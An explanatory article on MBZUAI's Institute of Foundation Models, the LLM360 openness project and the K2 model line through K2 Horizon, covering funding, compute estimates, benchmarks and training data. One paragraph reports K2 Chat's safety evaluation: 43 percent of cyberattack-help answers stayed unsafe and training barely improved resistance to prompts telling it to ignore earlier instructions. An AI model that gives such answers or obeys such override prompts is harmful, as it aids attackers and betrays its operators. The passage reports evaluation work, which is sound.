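# The Institute of Foundation Models and its K2 language models, from LLM360 to K2 Horizon

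## What are the Institute of Foundation Models and its K2 models?

K2 Horizon is a family of six large language models from the Institute of Foundation Models (IFM), a research lab of Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence (MBZUAI) in Abu Dhabi. A large language model is a neural network that reads and writes text, such as those behind ChatGPT and other chatbots. IFM released the six models on 3 September 2026. The smallest has 0.9 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that store what a neural network has learned, and IFM intends it for watches, phones and similar devices. The largest has 375 billion parameters and needs a server with several processors. The models and their code are under the Apache 2.0 licence, which lets anyone use, alter and sell them without paying.

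MBZUAI (2026) described K2 Horizon as the largest fully open model release in the history of AI. It is called "fully open" because IFM says it publishes the training text, the code and the records of the training as well as the model. Most developers who let people download their models publish little of what went into them. The Beijing company Moonshot AI, for example, released a larger model in this way, with a trillion parameters, more than a year before K2 Horizon.

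### The university, the institute and LLM360

The Institute of Foundation Models (IFM), a lab within the university MBZUAI, builds the K2 models. It follows the rules of LLM360, an older openness project.

MBZUAI, a research university devoted entirely to AI, launched IFM in May 2025 at an event in Mountain View, California. MBZUAI (2025) described the institute as a network of three labs, with a new one in Sunnyvale, in Silicon Valley, joining previously announced labs in Paris and Abu Dhabi. Besides the K2 language models, the institute works on PAN, a "world model" that simulates how a physical scene or a situation will develop. PAN was the centrepiece of the launch. The institute also took on Jais, an Arabic language model. MBZUAI was already crediting AI systems to an Institute of Foundation Models a year before the launch, in *Large language model K2-65B launches globally* (2024).

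LLM360 goes back further, to December 2023. Researchers at MBZUAI, the AI company Petuum and several American universities started it to publish everything that goes into a language model. *LLM360* (Liu, Qiao and colleagues, 2023) set out the idea and introduced the first two models. The "360" stands for openness from all angles. People have used the name for the release standard, the models that meet it and the group behind them. IFM has since absorbed most of LLM360. The chat version of the 2024 model is now under IFM's account on Hugging Face, the website where developers share models, although some of the sample code on IFM's *K2 Chat* page still uses the old LLM360 address.

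Eric Xing is the president of MBZUAI and the founder of IFM. He told Reuters that he wanted K2 Horizon to set a reference point for open releases and to show policymakers that a model can be open without performing worse (The Express Tribune, *Abu Dhabi AI institute releases fully open-source models with training data, code*, 2026). Hector Liu, who publishes as Zhengzhong Liu, directs IFM's Silicon Valley lab and led the development of the first K2 while he was head of engineering at Petuum.

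### How a language model is made

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given some text, it assigns each token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. The larger K2 Horizon models have vocabularies of about 250,000 tokens. To write, the model picks a token, adds it to the text and repeats the process.

The model learns to predict the next token during pre-training. Its parameters start out as random numbers, so its first predictions are worthless. The developers run text through the model, compare each prediction with the token that actually follows, and adjust the parameters slightly to make the right token more likely. They repeat this trillions of times. IFM's K2 Team reports in *K2-Horizon* (2026), the technical report that followed the release in November, that it pre-trained the 375-billion-parameter model on 15.1 trillion tokens of web text,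 code, mathematics, scientific literature and writing in several languages. This included a lot of synthetic data, which is text written by other models. IFM's pipelines produced roughly 10 trillion tokens of it for pre-training. The result is a base model, which contains a lot of knowledge and continues text fluently but is not yet much use as an assistant.

Mid-training continues the same exercise with different material. For the largest K2 Horizon model, IFM used about 1.9 trillion tokens of more carefully chosen text: long documents, worked reasoning, code, and records of models using tools. It also lengthened the context window, the number of tokens the model can take into account at once, from 8,000 in pre-training to 512,000 by the end.

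Post-training turns the resulting model into something people can use. It has two main methods. In supervised fine-tuning, the developers train the model on examples of the answers or actions they want. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts a task, such as fixing a program or finding a fact with a search engine. A verifier (a program or another model) scores the outcome, and the developers adjust the model's parameters to favour what scored well. Post-training the largest K2 Horizon model took 13.3 days of running time.

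Each stage starts from a checkpoint, a copy of the model saved at the end of the previous stage. That checkpoint can come from another organisation. Pre-training takes most of the computing power, so a lab that wants a strong model quickly can download someone else's base model and do only the last stage itself. IFM did this once, with K2 Think.

### Dense models, mixtures of experts and what the sizes mean

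Four of the six K2 Horizon models are dense, which means that every token passes through all of the model's parameters. The other two are mixtures of experts, in which most layers contain many small sub-networks, called "experts", and a router picks a few of them for each token. The 375B model has 61 layers. The first three are dense, and each of the rest has 192 experts, from which the router picks eight per token, and one additional expert that processes every token. The model uses about 23 billion parameters for each token, roughly 6 percent of the total, so its full name is 375B-A23B, where the A stands for "active".

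A computer has to hold all of a model's parameters in memory, but for each token it only does arithmetic with the active ones. K2 Horizon's dense 32B model takes up 70 gigabytes and its 36B-A4B mixture of experts takes up 75, so they need about the same memory. But the mixture of experts uses only about a seventh as many parameters per token.

The sizes in the names also exclude the tables that turn tokens into numbers at the start of the network and back into tokens at the end. The tables add little to the 375B model, which has 379 billion parameters in total, but they add a lot to the small models. With the tables included, the "7B" model has 9.0 billion parameters and the "3.7B" model has 5.1 billion, about a quarter of which are in the tables. MBZUAI's announcement puts the 3.7B model in the class of models under 4 billion parameters, which is correct only if the tables are excluded.

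### Open weights and full openness

A model's weights are the full set of its trained parameters, and anyone who has them can run the model. MBZUAI's *K2-V2* (2025) groups model developers by how much they release. OpenAI and Google keep the weights of their main models private and sell access to the models. Others, including Meta with Llama and Alibaba with Qwen, release open-weight models, whose weights people can download. A small group publishes fully open models, which under LLM360's standard also means releasing the training data, code, logs and intermediate checkpoints.

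The last distinction makes little difference to somebody who just wants a chatbot on their own machine, because open weights are enough to run and fine-tune a model. It matters to anyone studying why a model behaves as it does. If a model scores well on a test, it may be able to do the task, or it may remember the answers because the test questions were in its training text. Liu and colleagues gave this as one of their reasons for publishing the data, since outsiders can't search a corpus that the developer keeps private. Intermediate checkpoints let researchers see when in training an ability appeared, which they can't learn from the final weights alone.

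There is also a commercial argument for openness. Companies often train a base model further on their own documents, which can damage what it learned earlier. MBZUAI's *K2* (2025) argues that this is guesswork unless the company knows what the model was already trained on. That seems right, though one would expect a lab with an open model to say so.

### The line from 2023 to 2026

| Date | Release | Size | Starting point | What its makers published |
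|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2023 | Amber and CrystalCoder, LLM360's first models | 6.7B each | From scratch | Weights, data, code, logs; 360 and 143 checkpoints |
| 30 May 2024 | K2-65B, also known as K2 Diamond | 65B, dense | From scratch | Weights, data in training order, code, logs; 140 checkpoints |
| 9 September 2025 | K2 Think | 32B, dense | Alibaba's Qwen2.5-32B | Weights, code for fine-tuning and for running the system |
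| 5 December 2025 | K2-V2 | 70B, dense | From scratch | Weights, data for all stages, code, logs, checkpoints |
| 27 January 2026 | K2 Think V2 | 70B, dense | IFM's K2-V2 Instruct | Weights, reinforcement-learning data, training code |
| 3 September 2026 | K2 Horizon | 0.9B, 3.7B, 7B and 32B, dense; 36B-A4B and 375B-A23B, mixtures of experts | From scratch | Final weights; for the largest model, a promise of the rest |
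| November 2026 | K2 Horizon technical report | The same six models | The same | Report; list of 380 checkpoints, 21.6 terabytes of pre-training data, logs of 58 runs, 17 code repositories |

K2-65B came out of the original LLM360 partnership, and *LLM360 K2* (Liu, Tan and colleagues, 2025) describes training it from scratch on 1.4 trillion tokens. Despite its name, the next release, K2 Think, was built on Qwen2.5-32B, a base model whose weights Alibaba had published, rather than on K2-65B. Cheng, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *K2-Think*, gave Qwen2.5-32B their own post-training. They chose it because Alibaba had not tuned it for reasoning, which made for a fair test of their recipe, and they planned to apply the lessons to IFM's own models later. They published their weights and code, and the datasets they used were already public, but they could not publish Qwen's pre-training data because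 it was not theirs.

K2-V2 removed that dependence. IFM trained it from scratch on about 12 trillion tokens, as its K2 Team reports in *K2-V2* (2025), so despite its name it is not a continuation of K2-65B. K2 Think V2 also shares no weights with K2 Think. The team applied much the same reinforcement-learning recipe to K2-V2, the new 70B model, according to MBZUAI's *K2 Think V2* (2026). In the accompanying press release, MBZUAI (2026) called K2 Think V2 the first version to be open "from end-to-end", which implies that the original was not.

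The K2 Horizon announcement says that the family has "moved progressively toward end-to-end transparency", which slightly overstates how steady the progress was. K2-65B already came with its training data. K2 Think was less transparent, and K2-V2 reversed that decline.

"From scratch" refers to the models' parameters, not their design. Amber has the same architecture as Meta's LLaMA 7B, and three of the dense K2 Horizon models take their depth and width from Alibaba's Qwen3. IFM started with random parameters and did the training itself. Copying a published design is common in the field and does not transfer anything the other model learned.

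MBZUAI's announcement promised weights, code and training data with every model. But the model card for a compressed version of the largest one, Hugging Face's *K2 Horizon 375B A23B FP8*, listed only the final checkpoint as available, with the data, training code and other checkpoints still to come. By November the list of available items was long, but the 21.6 terabytes of data are for pre-training. For the later stages, IFM points to programs that others can use to generate such data again, rather than providing the data itself.

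### Other models with the name K2

IFM's K2 is named after the second-highest mountain on Earth. The name is popular, so a search for "K2" and "language model" mostly returns results about other things.

The name "K2" usually refers to Kimi K2, the trillion-parameter model from the Beijing company Moonshot AI. Kimi K2 is a mixture of experts with 32 billion active parameters, according to the Kimi Team's report, *Kimi K2*. It has open weights and no connection to Abu Dhabi. IFM used the name more than a year before Moonshot, but Kimi K2 appeared in July 2025, two months before K2 Think, and VentureBeat opened its article on K2 Think by warning readers not to confuse the two. Moonshot later added to the confusion by releasing a reasoning model called Kimi K2 Thinking, which it shortens to "K2 Thinking" in the announcement quoted on the programmer Simon Willison's weblog.

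In August 2026, weeks before K2 Horizon, the Korean company SKT described a third K2, unrelated to the other two, in its *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026). The model is a mixture of experts with 688 billion parameters.

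## Who funds the institute, what computers does it use and what is its strategy?

IFM is part of a state university, so most of its money presumably comes from the government of Abu Dhabi. The amount is hard to say because MBZUAI's launch announcements and the institute's page about itself give neither a budget nor a number of staff. Its computing is easier to estimate because IFM publishes enough about its training runs to work out how big each one was.

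### Public money and a government-appointed board

Sheikh Khalifa bin Zayed Al Nahyan, then the ruler of Abu Dhabi, founded MBZUAI by law in September 2019. The law, printed in *The Ninth Edition* (2019) of Abu Dhabi's Official Gazette, makes the university a separate legal person but has it answer to the Executive Council, which governs the emirate. It lists annual appropriations from the Abu Dhabi government first among the university's sources of income, before fees, investment returns and donations. Companies and public bodies can also pay for particular research, and the university spends that money outside its regular budget. Each year the trustees send a draft budget to the Executive Council for approval. Outside auditors check the accounts, but the law does not require the university to publish them.

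The university has enough money to support research elsewhere. It backs a programme with the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) that funds several joint projects a year, each led by one researcher from MIT and one from the university, according to MIT News.

In February 2025 Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed Al Nahyan, the deputy ruler, replaced most of the trustees, as MBZUAI announced in *Tahnoon bin Zayed issues resolution to reconstitute Board of Trustees* (2025). Sheikh Tahnoon also chairs G42, Abu Dhabi's state-backed AI conglomerate, and MGX, a fund Abu Dhabi formed to invest up to $100 billion in AI. The new chairman of the trustees, Khaldoon Al Mubarak, runs the sovereign wealth fund Mubadala and sits on the boards of G42 and MGX. The other trustees include G42's chief executive and general counsel, the chair of Abu Dhabi's finance department, the secretary general of the Executive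 Council and Lisa Su, who runs the American chipmaker AMD. Only two of the nine trustees, Xing and Daniela Rus of MIT, are academics.

Middle East AI News reported in *MBZUAI board change signals new phase in university's development* that four of MGX's five directors were among the trustees, and concluded that the university had moved closer to Abu Dhabi's executive and investment leadership. That is a fair reading, because Al Mubarak, the chairman who submits the university's budget, also sits on the Executive Council, which approves it.

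### G42, Cerebras and Petuum

G42 has mostly appeared as a partner in IFM's launches. MBZUAI named it as co-launcher of K2 Think in September 2025, and issued the press release for K2 Think V2 together with G42 and Cerebras, an American chip company. The university had already worked with Cerebras and Core42, a G42 subsidiary, to launch the Arabic model Jais in August 2023. The announcements give no financial terms, so they don't show whether G42 pays for any of IFM's work. By the time K2 Horizon launched, MBZUAI was presenting the models as IFM's alone.

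Cerebras makes each of its processors from a whole silicon wafer. The processor is 56 times the size of the largest graphics processing unit (GPU), the type of chip on which most labs train their models. Cerebras runs finished K2 models for users, and its speed was one of the selling points of K2 Think. IFM trained K2-65B, K2-V2 and K2 Horizon on NVIDIA GPUs. Jais may be an exception, since labindex's *MBZUAI*, an anonymous directory, lists a December 2025 model called Jais 2 as trained on Cerebras machines.

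Petuum, which Xing co-founded, mattered most at the beginning. The K2-65B report by Liu and colleagues has 25 authors, six of whom worked at Petuum, including Liu, who also had a post at MBZUAI. Xing listed MBZUAI and Carnegie Mellon University as his affiliations. The title pages of the K2-V2 and K2 Horizon reports name only IFM and MBZUAI, so MBZUAI seems to have taken the work in-house.

### Three offices

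MBZUAI first launched an institute called IFM on 17 October 2023, as its *Innovation accelerated* (2023) records. The university planned a research centre for the UAE and its region, with models for language, images and biological data and uses in medicine, finance and environmental engineering. In May 2025 the institute expanded into a network of labs in three countries. MBZUAI now gives that month as the launch date, as does the Abu Dhabi newspaper Aletihad (2026).

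The Institute of Foundation Models says it is headquartered in Abu Dhabi, where the university supplies students and faculty. Its lab in Sunnyvale, California, exists mainly for recruitment and contacts. At the lab's opening, Xing said it would give the institute access to people who know how to turn research into working products at scale. MBZUAI's invitation called it a US base of operations for researchers working with industry and universities. The lab also seems to be the centre of the K2 work, since the two contacts on both the K2-V2 and K2 Horizon reports are Xing and the lab's director, Hector Liu.

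MBZUAI does not assign Paris a project of its own. It gives only a general reason for having offices abroad, which is to draw talent from the world's leading AI centres while keeping the development of its models based in the UAE. Under the 2019 law, any branch outside the emirate needs the Executive Council's approval, so opening a foreign lab is a government decision as well as an academic one.

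### The computers

The team trained K2-65B on 480 of NVIDIA's A100 GPUs in 60 servers, with four spare servers. NVIDIA hosted and maintained the machines in its cloud. The team needed the spares because the GPUs worked in lockstep, and a single failure forced the whole job to restart.

By K2-V2, IFM had moved to the H200, a newer NVIDIA chip with 141 gigabytes of memory, compared with the A100's 80. Each server holds eight of them. *K2-V2* does not give the total number of GPUs in its description of the cluster, but other numbers in the report imply it. The model trained on 1,200 stretches of text at a time. Each copy of the model was spread across a group of eight GPUs, and each group handled three stretches. That makes 400 groups, or about 3,200 GPUs. For mid-training, the team halved the number of servers. At 700 watts each, 3,200 H200s draw 2.2 megawatts, excluding cooling and other equipment.

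K2 Horizon ran on servers of the same type. According to *K2-Horizon*, the K2 Team shares the fleet with other workloads, and a scheduler decides which job takes priority. *K2-Horizon* gives no total for the cluster either, and the 3,200 GPUs of the earlier run may have been only part of what IFM could use. Amazon's cloud service, AWS, stores backup copies of the checkpoints.

IFM relies on other companies' machines to offer the finished models to customers. Its partners for K2 Horizon are Cerebras, AWS, the Dutch cloud company Nebius and Compass, which is presumably Core42's model-serving platform of that name.

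IFM does not say who owns the H200 cluster or which country it is in. The location matters because in October 2023 the US government extended its licence requirement for advanced AI chips to the UAE and a number of other countries, and the H200 is powerful enough to be covered. A cluster in Abu Dhabi would therefore have needed a US licence, while one in California would not. By the summer of 2025, American policy was becoming more favourable to such exports. In the Fortune newsletter *What Eric Xing’s Abu Dhabi project says about the next phase*, Goldman (2025) reported that the White House was about to publish a strategy for selling more American AI abroad, with the Commerce Department leading work on data centres overseas.

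### How much computing the models took

There is a standard rule of thumb for the arithmetic in a training run:

operations ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

Processing one token takes about two operations for each active parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more, for a total of six. For the largest K2 Horizon model, multiplying six by 23.6 billion active parameters and 15.1 trillion tokens gives about 2.1 × 10²⁴ operations.

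The table applies the rule to all the models that IFM and its predecessors in the K2 line trained from scratch. The parameter and token counts come from the three technical reports, and the operation counts are estimates.

| Model | Active parameters | Pre-training tokens | Pre-training, estimated (10²⁴ operations) | Mid-training, estimated (10²⁴ operations) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| K2-65B | 65B | 1.4 trillion | 0.55 | 0.03 |
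| K2-V2 | 70B | 12.25 trillion | 5.1 | 1.1 |
| K2 Horizon 0.9B | 0.9B | 5.0 trillion | 0.03 | under 0.01 |
| K2 Horizon 3.7B | 3.8B | 21.9 trillion | 0.50 | 0.04 |
| K2 Horizon 7B | 6.9B | 21.9 trillion | 0.91 | 0.08 |
| K2 Horizon 32B | 32.2B | 21.9 trillion | 4.2 | 0.37 |
| K2 Horizon 36B-A4B | 4.7B | 21.9 trillion | 0.61 | 0.05 |
| K2 Horizon 375B-A23B | 23.6B | 15.1 trillion | 2.1 | 0.27 |

For K2-65B, the mid-training column shows the second long-context stage. The estimates for this model also agree with a published comparison. Liu and colleagues reported that training K2-65B took about 35 percent fewer operations than training Meta's Llama 2 70B. Meta trained Llama 2 on 2 trillion tokens, so the rule gives 0.84 × 10²⁴ operations for the 70B model. The estimate for K2-65B is 0.55 × 10²⁴, which is 35 percent lower.

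By this estimate, pre-training the flagship took half as much computation as pre-training the dense 32B model in the same family, which uses more parameters for each token and was trained on more text. It also took well under half as much as K2-V2, which remains the largest single training run of the line. In MBZUAI's announcement, "largest" refers to the number of parameters. Pre-training all six K2 Horizon models took about 8.4 × 10²⁴ operations in total, 1.6 times the figure for K2-V2 alone. The larger increase came earlier, between K2-65B and K2-V2, when computation rose more than ninefold in a year and a half.

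Halving the arithmetic does not necessarily halve the cost, because mixtures of experts tend to use hardware less efficiently than dense models. Their chips spend more time passing data to one another. The rule also leaves out small experiments, post-training, the stretches of training that IFM discarded when a run went wrong, and the generation of K2 Horizon's synthetic text.

No budget has been published, so the costs can only be estimated. An H200 can do roughly 10¹⁵ operations per second at its peak, and 40 percent of that is a good rate for a real training run. At that rate, K2-V2's pre-training would have taken about 3.6 million GPU-hours, or between six and seven weeks on 3,200 GPUs. If an H200 rents for $3 an hour, that is about $11 million, and pre-training the whole K2 Horizon family would cost about $18 million. These sums cover only the successful runs. Staff, experiments and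 data must have made the total cost of either project considerably higher.

### What the institute wants to achieve

MBZUAI presents IFM primarily as a national project. When it opened the Silicon Valley lab, MBZUAI called the move a step in the UAE's long-term plan to diversify its economy. At the launch of K2 Horizon, Xing described the UAE as "a country that decided to build AI rather than wait for it". The government funds the university and is also its customer, since the university trains 80,000 federal employees to work with AI agents.

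The K2 models were sometimes described as more independent than they were. The National's *UAE’s MBZUAI launches K2 Think, a smaller AI system* (2025) included the claim that the UAE now had "a home-grown technology", although K2 Think's base model came from Alibaba. The university began to use the term "fully sovereign" with K2 Think V2, which IFM built on its own base model.

Openness is the second part of the strategy. Xing told Goldman that open models put pressure on closed ones, and that without them fewer people could build with AI or even understand it. He was thinking especially of countries and researchers outside the United States and China. But as the technology site tbreak pointed out, a lab still needs a great deal of computing power to reproduce a frontier model, however much its makers publish. On the estimates above, repeating the pre-training of K2-V2 would take thousands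 of GPUs running for weeks. Most outsiders will get more use out of the data, the intermediate checkpoints and the smaller models.

Part of IFM's strategy is to offer smaller models alongside its flagship. It offers the 0.9B model for devices in energy, logistics, healthcare and public services, and the 375B model for large companies. It also promotes a routing system that sends each task to the cheapest suitable model, so a developer could start with a small model and move to a larger one without rebuilding an application. Most of these models took relatively little computation to produce. Pre-training the 0.9B, 3.7B, 7B and 36B-A4B models together took about as much as pre-training the flagship.

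Jais addresses the shortage of good language models for Arabic. It covers Modern Standard Arabic and regional dialects, and MBZUAI has promised to add more languages. Arabic text from Jais made up about 2 percent of K2-V2's pre-training data, and IFM designed that model's vocabulary to handle both English and Arabic efficiently. IFM engineers have also contributed to similar models for Hindi (Nanda) and Kazakh (Sherkala). According to Middle East AI News, G42's research arm, Inception, developed Nanda with MBZUAI under an agreement between the UAE and India on digital infrastructure.

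PAN, the world model, is a longer-term bet. It takes in language, video, spatial data and physical actions and predicts the world's next state. An agent could test a plan in the simulation before acting on it, which would be useful for robots and self-driving cars. Xing complained to Goldman that people were building "pretty video generators" and calling them world models, when the point is to reason about cause and effect.

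### What the UAE gains

According to Goldman, the UAE wants influence over how AI develops and is not trying to win the AI race. She writes that it is making itself a preferred partner for American companies such as OpenAI and Oracle. A university that publishes its research openly helps with that. Xing described MBZUAI to her as an "ambassador center" for American research norms in the Middle East, and argued that if the United States did not support such institutions, other countries would set the direction of AI.

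Middle East AI News emphasises MBZUAI's domestic role, crediting it with supplying the country with graduates, preparing government executives for AI and becoming a hub for start-ups. On this view, the models are one of the university's several products, and the university would be worth its budget to Abu Dhabi even if few people used K2.

Both accounts are sympathetic. Goldman's is based on an interview with Xing, who has good reason to tell an American reporter that his university serves American interests. The same university stresses sovereignty when it announces a model from Abu Dhabi. The two messages are compatible, since a country can be an ally and still want its own technology, but they are clearly meant for different audiences.

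Dependence on American hardware also weakens IFM's claim to sovereignty. IFM can now build a model without anyone else's weights, but it trained every K2 model from scratch on chips from NVIDIA, and Cerebras helps to serve them. Both companies are American. People who have already downloaded the weights can keep using them whatever the US government later decides, but publishing weights doesn't secure chips for the next model. IFM's work therefore depends on Abu Dhabi's good relations with the United States, which the institute is also supposed to promote.

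## What did LLM360 mean by a fully open model, and what was the first K2?

By late 2023 anyone could download a capable language model, but companies were disclosing less and less about how they made them. In the founding LLM360 paper, Liu and colleagues compared 14 earlier releases. Meta had described the mix of text used to train its first LLaMA model in February 2023, but not the mix used for Llama 2 that July. In September the French company Mistral released the weights of its first model and little else.

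As a result, outsiders could not check the training text for biases or repeat the work. OpenLLaMA, a model trained on a public reconstruction of LLaMA's data, did not fully match LLaMA's scores, so Meta had presumably done something to the data or the training that it had not described.

### What the standard requires

LLM360's remedy was to publish everything that goes into a training run and everything that comes out of it.

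| What the developer publishes | What other people can do with it |
|---|---|
| The training text and the code that cleaned it | Look for biases and leaked test questions; avoid repeating the same text in further training |
| The order in which the model saw the text | Study which passages it memorises, and when |
| Training code and settings | Repeat the run, or borrow its engineering |
| Intermediate checkpoints, with optimizer states | See when an ability appears; restart training from the middle |
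| Logs and test scores from the whole run | Study failures, such as sudden jumps in the error |

Optimizer states are running averages of recent adjustments, and the training algorithm uses these averages to decide the next adjustment. A run that restarts without them does not continue exactly as it would have without the interruption.

Other groups had already published most of these things. The closest predecessor was *Pythia*, a family of models with up to 12 billion parameters and 154 published checkpoints. But Pythia's training used only 0.3 trillion tokens, and LLM360 wanted the same openness for models trained on more than a trillion, which was normal by then. LLM360's standard is a set of recommendations that developers apply to themselves, and other organisations define open-source AI differently.

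### Amber and CrystalCoder

The LLM360 team kept its first two models, the 6.7-billion-parameter Amber and CrystalCoder, fairly conventional. *Crystal* (2024), a later paper on CrystalCoder, explains that public datasets and familiar designs make a release easier for others to use.

For Amber, the team combined existing public collections of web pages, code, books and papers without further cleaning. It shuffled the resulting 1.26 trillion tokens, divided them into 360 equal blocks and saved a checkpoint after training on each block. At the speed Liu and colleagues reported, the training would have taken 224 GPUs about 25 days.

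Amber's results were modest even for the time. It scored 30.8 percent on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge on which guessing gives 25 percent. LLaMA 7B, whose design Amber copied, scored 35.7. The team suspected the data was to blame, since Meta had never described LLaMA's exact dataset, but it also listed its own mistakes. It had saved some early checkpoints at reduced precision. Four of the 360 data blocks also made the loss, the measure of the model's prediction error, become undefined wherever the team put them in the sequence, so the team gave up on them.

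LLM360 had also failed to save Amber's optimizer states, so every restart reset them. Amber therefore fell short of LLM360's standard on the day LLM360 announced it. The founding paper reports this failure, but its comparison table marks Amber's optimizer states with a tick. The K2-65B report later corrected the table.

CrystalCoder did better, scoring 48.8 on MMLU and solving 28.4 percent of the problems in HumanEval, a test of short Python programs. Its average score across language and code was slightly higher than that of Meta's CodeLlama 7B and well below that of Mistral 7B. The team trained it on 1.38 trillion tokens using a Cerebras supercomputer, starting with general text, then mixing in code, and finishing mostly with Python and web programming.

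Liu and colleagues used Amber to show what the checkpoints and the data order were good for. They took 1,000 passages from each block of training text, gave selected checkpoints the first 32 tokens of each passage and compared the next 32 with the original:

memorisation score = tokens reproduced correctly ÷ 32

More than 1 percent of the passages scored 1, which means the model reproduced them word for word. Each checkpoint was best at reproducing the text it had been trained on most recently. Scores for older text fell slightly, then rose again as training continued.

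Putting sensitive text early in training may do little to protect it from being memorised. *Pythia* (2023) tested directly whether training order affects memorisation and found a small effect. Recency may matter in the middle of a run and fade by the end, though neither study establishes that. Researchers still have to train a large model to find out which passages it will memorise, according to *Position* (2026), which calls for more study of how models change during training.

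### K2-65B

The first K2 was an attempt to do all this with a model ten times as large. The LLM360 partners released it in May 2024, and Liu and colleagues called it the first fully open model as large as 65 billion parameters. Its design closely follows Meta's LLaMA 65B.

Almost half of the text in the main training stage came from RefinedWeb, a public collection of filtered web pages. Code made up about 10 percent and mathematics 1 percent. The team repeated Wikipedia six times, and books, patents and the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange three times, because it considered these sources valuable. As with Amber, it divided the data into 360 blocks, this time giving each block nearly the same mix of sources. That makes the checkpoints easier to compare, because a difference between two of them is unlikely to come from a change in the type of text.

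A second, much shorter stage of 69 billion tokens lengthened the context window from 2,048 tokens to 8,192. The team also used a very different data mix for this stage, with 40 percent mathematics and 30 percent code.

For about 35 percent less computation, K2-65B came out about level with Llama 2 70B on average:

| Test | K2-65B | LLaMA 65B | Llama 2 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 64.8 | 59.7 | 65.4 |
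| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 50.2 | 47.0 | 52.6 |
| HumanEval, one attempt (code) | 32.0 | 22.8 | 30.0 |
| MedQA (medical exam questions) | 53.7 | 46.2 | 56.2 |
| PubMedQA (biomedical research) | 78.6 | 76.4 | 74.4 |
| Average of 21 scores | 57.2 | 53.8 | 57.1 |

K2-65B's tie with Llama 2 depends on counting each of the two code tests twice in the average, once for a single attempt and once for ten. K2-65B had its largest leads on these tests. If the average includes only the single-attempt score for each code test, Llama 2 is ahead by about half a point. Of the 21 scores, K2-65B was higher on 8 and lower on 13. The report also credits K2-65B with better mathematical reasoning than Llama 2 and lists MedQA as a win, but K2-65B scored lower on both mathematics tests and on MedQA. Its lead in code is real, and matching Llama 2 this closely with a third less computation was still a good result.

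A month before K2-65B came out, Meta released Llama 3, which was trained on more than ten times as many tokens (15 trillion). Its 70-billion-parameter chat version scored 78.6 on MMLU, against 63.5 for K2 Chat. Liu and colleagues argued that publishing K2-65B added no new safety risk because people could already download a better model.

They did still train the chat model to refuse dangerous requests. Across 17 sets of test prompts, the share of safe answers rose from 51.5 to 77.5 percent. On requests for help with cyberattacks, the share rose from 3 to 57 percent, so 43 percent of the answers were still unsafe. The training hardly changed how well the model resisted prompts designed to make it ignore earlier instructions, such as an instruction to keep a password secret.

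### Publishing the failures

Loss normally falls during training, quickly at first and then slowly, but K2-65B's loss sometimes jumped. Liu and colleagues called most of these spikes benign. The training code limits the size of each adjustment to the model, so a few bad steps do little damage. But some spikes lasted more than 100 steps, and the model's test scores got worse. The team called these malignant, went back to an earlier checkpoint and resumed training from there.

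Training had two major malignant spikes. The team let training continue for a while after each one before going back to an earlier point, and published the damaged checkpoints separately so that others could study what had gone wrong. A company selling access to a model would have little reason to do this. IFM still reports such problems, and *K2-Horizon* counts even the spikes in stretches of training that IFM discarded.

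The team also published the model's answers throughout training. It ran 120 checkpoints on all 1,319 questions in GSM8K. The overall score rose almost in a straight line, but results on individual questions were less steady. No checkpoint in the first third of training could work out how many dozen eggs a man eats in 60 days, but all of the last 20 could. Twenty checkpoints in a row in the first half of training correctly answered a question about a bet over oranges, but only one of the last 20 did. One of the wrong answers calculated two-fifths of 60 as 48 instead of 24.

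Liu and colleagues rightly presented these as observations that need further study, since anyone who searches 1,319 questions for unusual histories will find some. Still, when a developer publishes only the final model, nobody else can see which abilities it lost during training.

### The TxT360 corpus

K2-65B used other people's datasets because LLM360 was still building its own. LLM360 released that corpus, *TxT360*, in October 2024 (Tang, Ranjan and colleagues, 2024). It combines 99 snapshots of the web from Common Crawl, a public web archive, with 14 sources that were edited more carefully, such as scientific papers, court opinions, patents and Wikipedia. It contains no code. After cleaning, it came to about 5 trillion tokens, nearly all from the web.

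The team extracted the main text from Common Crawl's archived web pages, because the plain-text versions Common Crawl provides include a lot of menus and advertisements. It kept only pages in English, dropped known adult sites and pages full of symbols or repetition, and removed personal details such as phone numbers. It also tested rules from earlier projects but did not adopt them all. It rejected a common rule that deletes every line that doesn't end in a punctuation mark, because the rule would have thrown out more than 16 percent of the documents, many of them good.

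Most of the remaining text consisted of copies. According to *K2-V2*, the team had 48.8 billion documents after filtering, and removing exact duplicates brought this down to 40.2 billion. Near-duplicates, such as two privacy policies that differ only in the company's name, are harder to find, because nobody can compare 40 billion documents pair by pair. The team used a method called MinHash. It breaks each document into short overlapping fragments, converts the fragments to numbers in 128 different ways, and keeps only the smallest number each time. The 128 numbers act as a fingerprint. For any two documents,

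share of matching numbers ≈ fragments in both documents ÷ fragments in either document

so similar documents have similar fingerprints, and a computer can group them without rereading the text. From each group the team kept one document, preferring edited sources to web pages and newer versions to older ones. About 6.4 billion web documents were left.

Removing so much text was not certain to help. *The FineWeb Datasets* (2024), which describes a rival web corpus, reports that removing duplicates across all snapshots never worked better than removing them within each snapshot separately. One possible reason is that good pages stay online for years and get reposted, so deleting the copies leaves good pages no more common than junk. LLM360 deleted the copies but recorded how many there had been, so users can repeat widely copied documents as often as they like. The corpus's download page, *TxT360*,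 gives a recipe that expands the 5 trillion tokens to more than 15 trillion this way.

The number of copies is a rough guide to quality at best. The example on the download page, a 2017 blog post about LG televisions, had 166 copies across 57 snapshots. The largest groups, with a thousand copies or more, are mostly disclaimers and terms and conditions.

The team reported good results for TxT360 against some earlier datasets, but not all. In *Comparison with DCLM-baseline* on Hugging Face, the user hankcs asked how it compared with DCLM-baseline, another strong open corpus. The team answered that it had trained 8-billion-parameter models on part of each corpus. After about 800 billion tokens, the model trained on DCLM-baseline scored about 36 on MMLU, while the one trained on TxT360 scored close to random guessing. The two models scored similarly on some other tests. The MMLU result suggests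 that the original TxT360 needed more filtering for quality. The team later added a filtered subset that keeps about 22 percent of the web documents, and IFM used both the full corpus and the subset to train K2-V2.

### What outsiders found

Some people outside LLM360 have learned things from these releases, mostly from Amber, that they could not have learned from the final weights alone. This is some evidence that full openness is useful to science.

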